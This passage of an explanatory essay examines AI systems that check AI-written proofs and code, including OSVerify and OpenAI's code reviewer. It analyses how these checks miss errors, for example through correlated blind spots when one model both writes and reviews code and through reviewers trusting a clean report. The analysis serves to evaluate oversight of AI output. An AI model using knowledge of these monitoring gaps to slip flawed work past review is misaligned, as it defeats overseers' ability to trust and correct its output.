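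The other was an AI-written proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. OSVerify found a major error in the first version, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three more AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

If each of the twelve checks of the Manin draft had had an independent 20% chance of finding the error, all twelve would have missed it only 7% of the time. All twelve did miss it, so either the error was very hard for these models to find or the checks were very similar. In either case, twelve clean reports are much weaker evidence that a draft is correct than a reader might expect from their number.

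These cases show that OSVerify can find errors that other AI checks miss, but not how often it does. Its developers chose which cases to describe, and they had less reason to include a paper in which OSVerify missed an error that ordinary checks caught. They also don't report how many false objections it raised to these papers.

### Automated code review

In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that helped people find bugs in AI-written code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say that CriticGPT influenced their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use. Their newer AI reviewer can read the whole codebase, not just the changed lines, and can run programs. In their tests, this access helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

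By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change within it. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a slightly higher miss rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

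Let S be the time lost later if a fault is missed, V the time needed to check a comment, and F the further harm from a false alarm, measured in time. A comment is worth making when its chance of being right is more than (V + F)/(S + F). Say checking takes 5 minutes and the patience lost to a false alarm is equivalent to another 10. For a bug that would waste an hour later, the reviewer should comment if at least 21% sure. For a slip that would waste 6 minutes, the threshold is 94%, and for a fault that would waste 100 hours, it is 0.25%. A setting that suits everyday programming could therefore suppress far too many comments on code that controls something dangerous.

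Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This only approximates the share of comments that were right, since an author may make a needless change or ignore a real bug. It also doesn't count the bugs the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known problems in OpenAI's own code to see how much it missed. It found a large share of the serious ones, even when it used only a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But an earlier AI reviewer had flagged these problems and people had then confirmed them, so the test left out any bug that both reviewers would miss.

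The reviewer also found fewer of the known problems in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, than in code written by people. The same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex code, so shared errors may partly explain the difference. Codex's code may also differ from human code in other ways that make its problems harder to spot.

### When nobody objects

All of these systems need someone to judge the objections, and the choice differs:

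| System | Who rules on an objection | What happens if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' fact-checking | The specialist who first judged the claim | The specialist's verdict stands |
| OSVerify | A separate run of an AI model | The proof goes to a human expert |
| OpenAI's code reviewer | Usually the author of the code | The change moves on without a comment |
| AAAI's AI review | The conference's reviewers and committee | They decide using the other reviews |

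The specialists had to decide whether their own earlier verdicts were wrong, and the programmers had to decide whether to accept criticism of their own code, so either group could be too quick to dismiss an objection. With OSVerify, experts see only the proofs that pass, so nobody may notice if it rejects a correct one.

Unlike a proof assistant, which accepts only steps it can verify, these systems accept anything to which nobody objects. The absence of an objection is therefore evidence of correctness only if a real error would probably have drawn one. Suppose 30% of code changes contain a serious bug, and a reviewer comments on 60% of those and on 20% of the sound ones. About 18% of the changes that receive no comment would still contain a serious bug.

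Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. Suppose a programmer and an AI reviewer each miss 40% of bugs, independently of each other. If both read carefully, together they miss 16%. If the programmer starts skimming code that the AI reviewer has passed, and misses 80% of the bugs left in it, together they miss 32%. If the programmer stops reading altogether, they miss 40%, the same as before the team had an AI reviewer.
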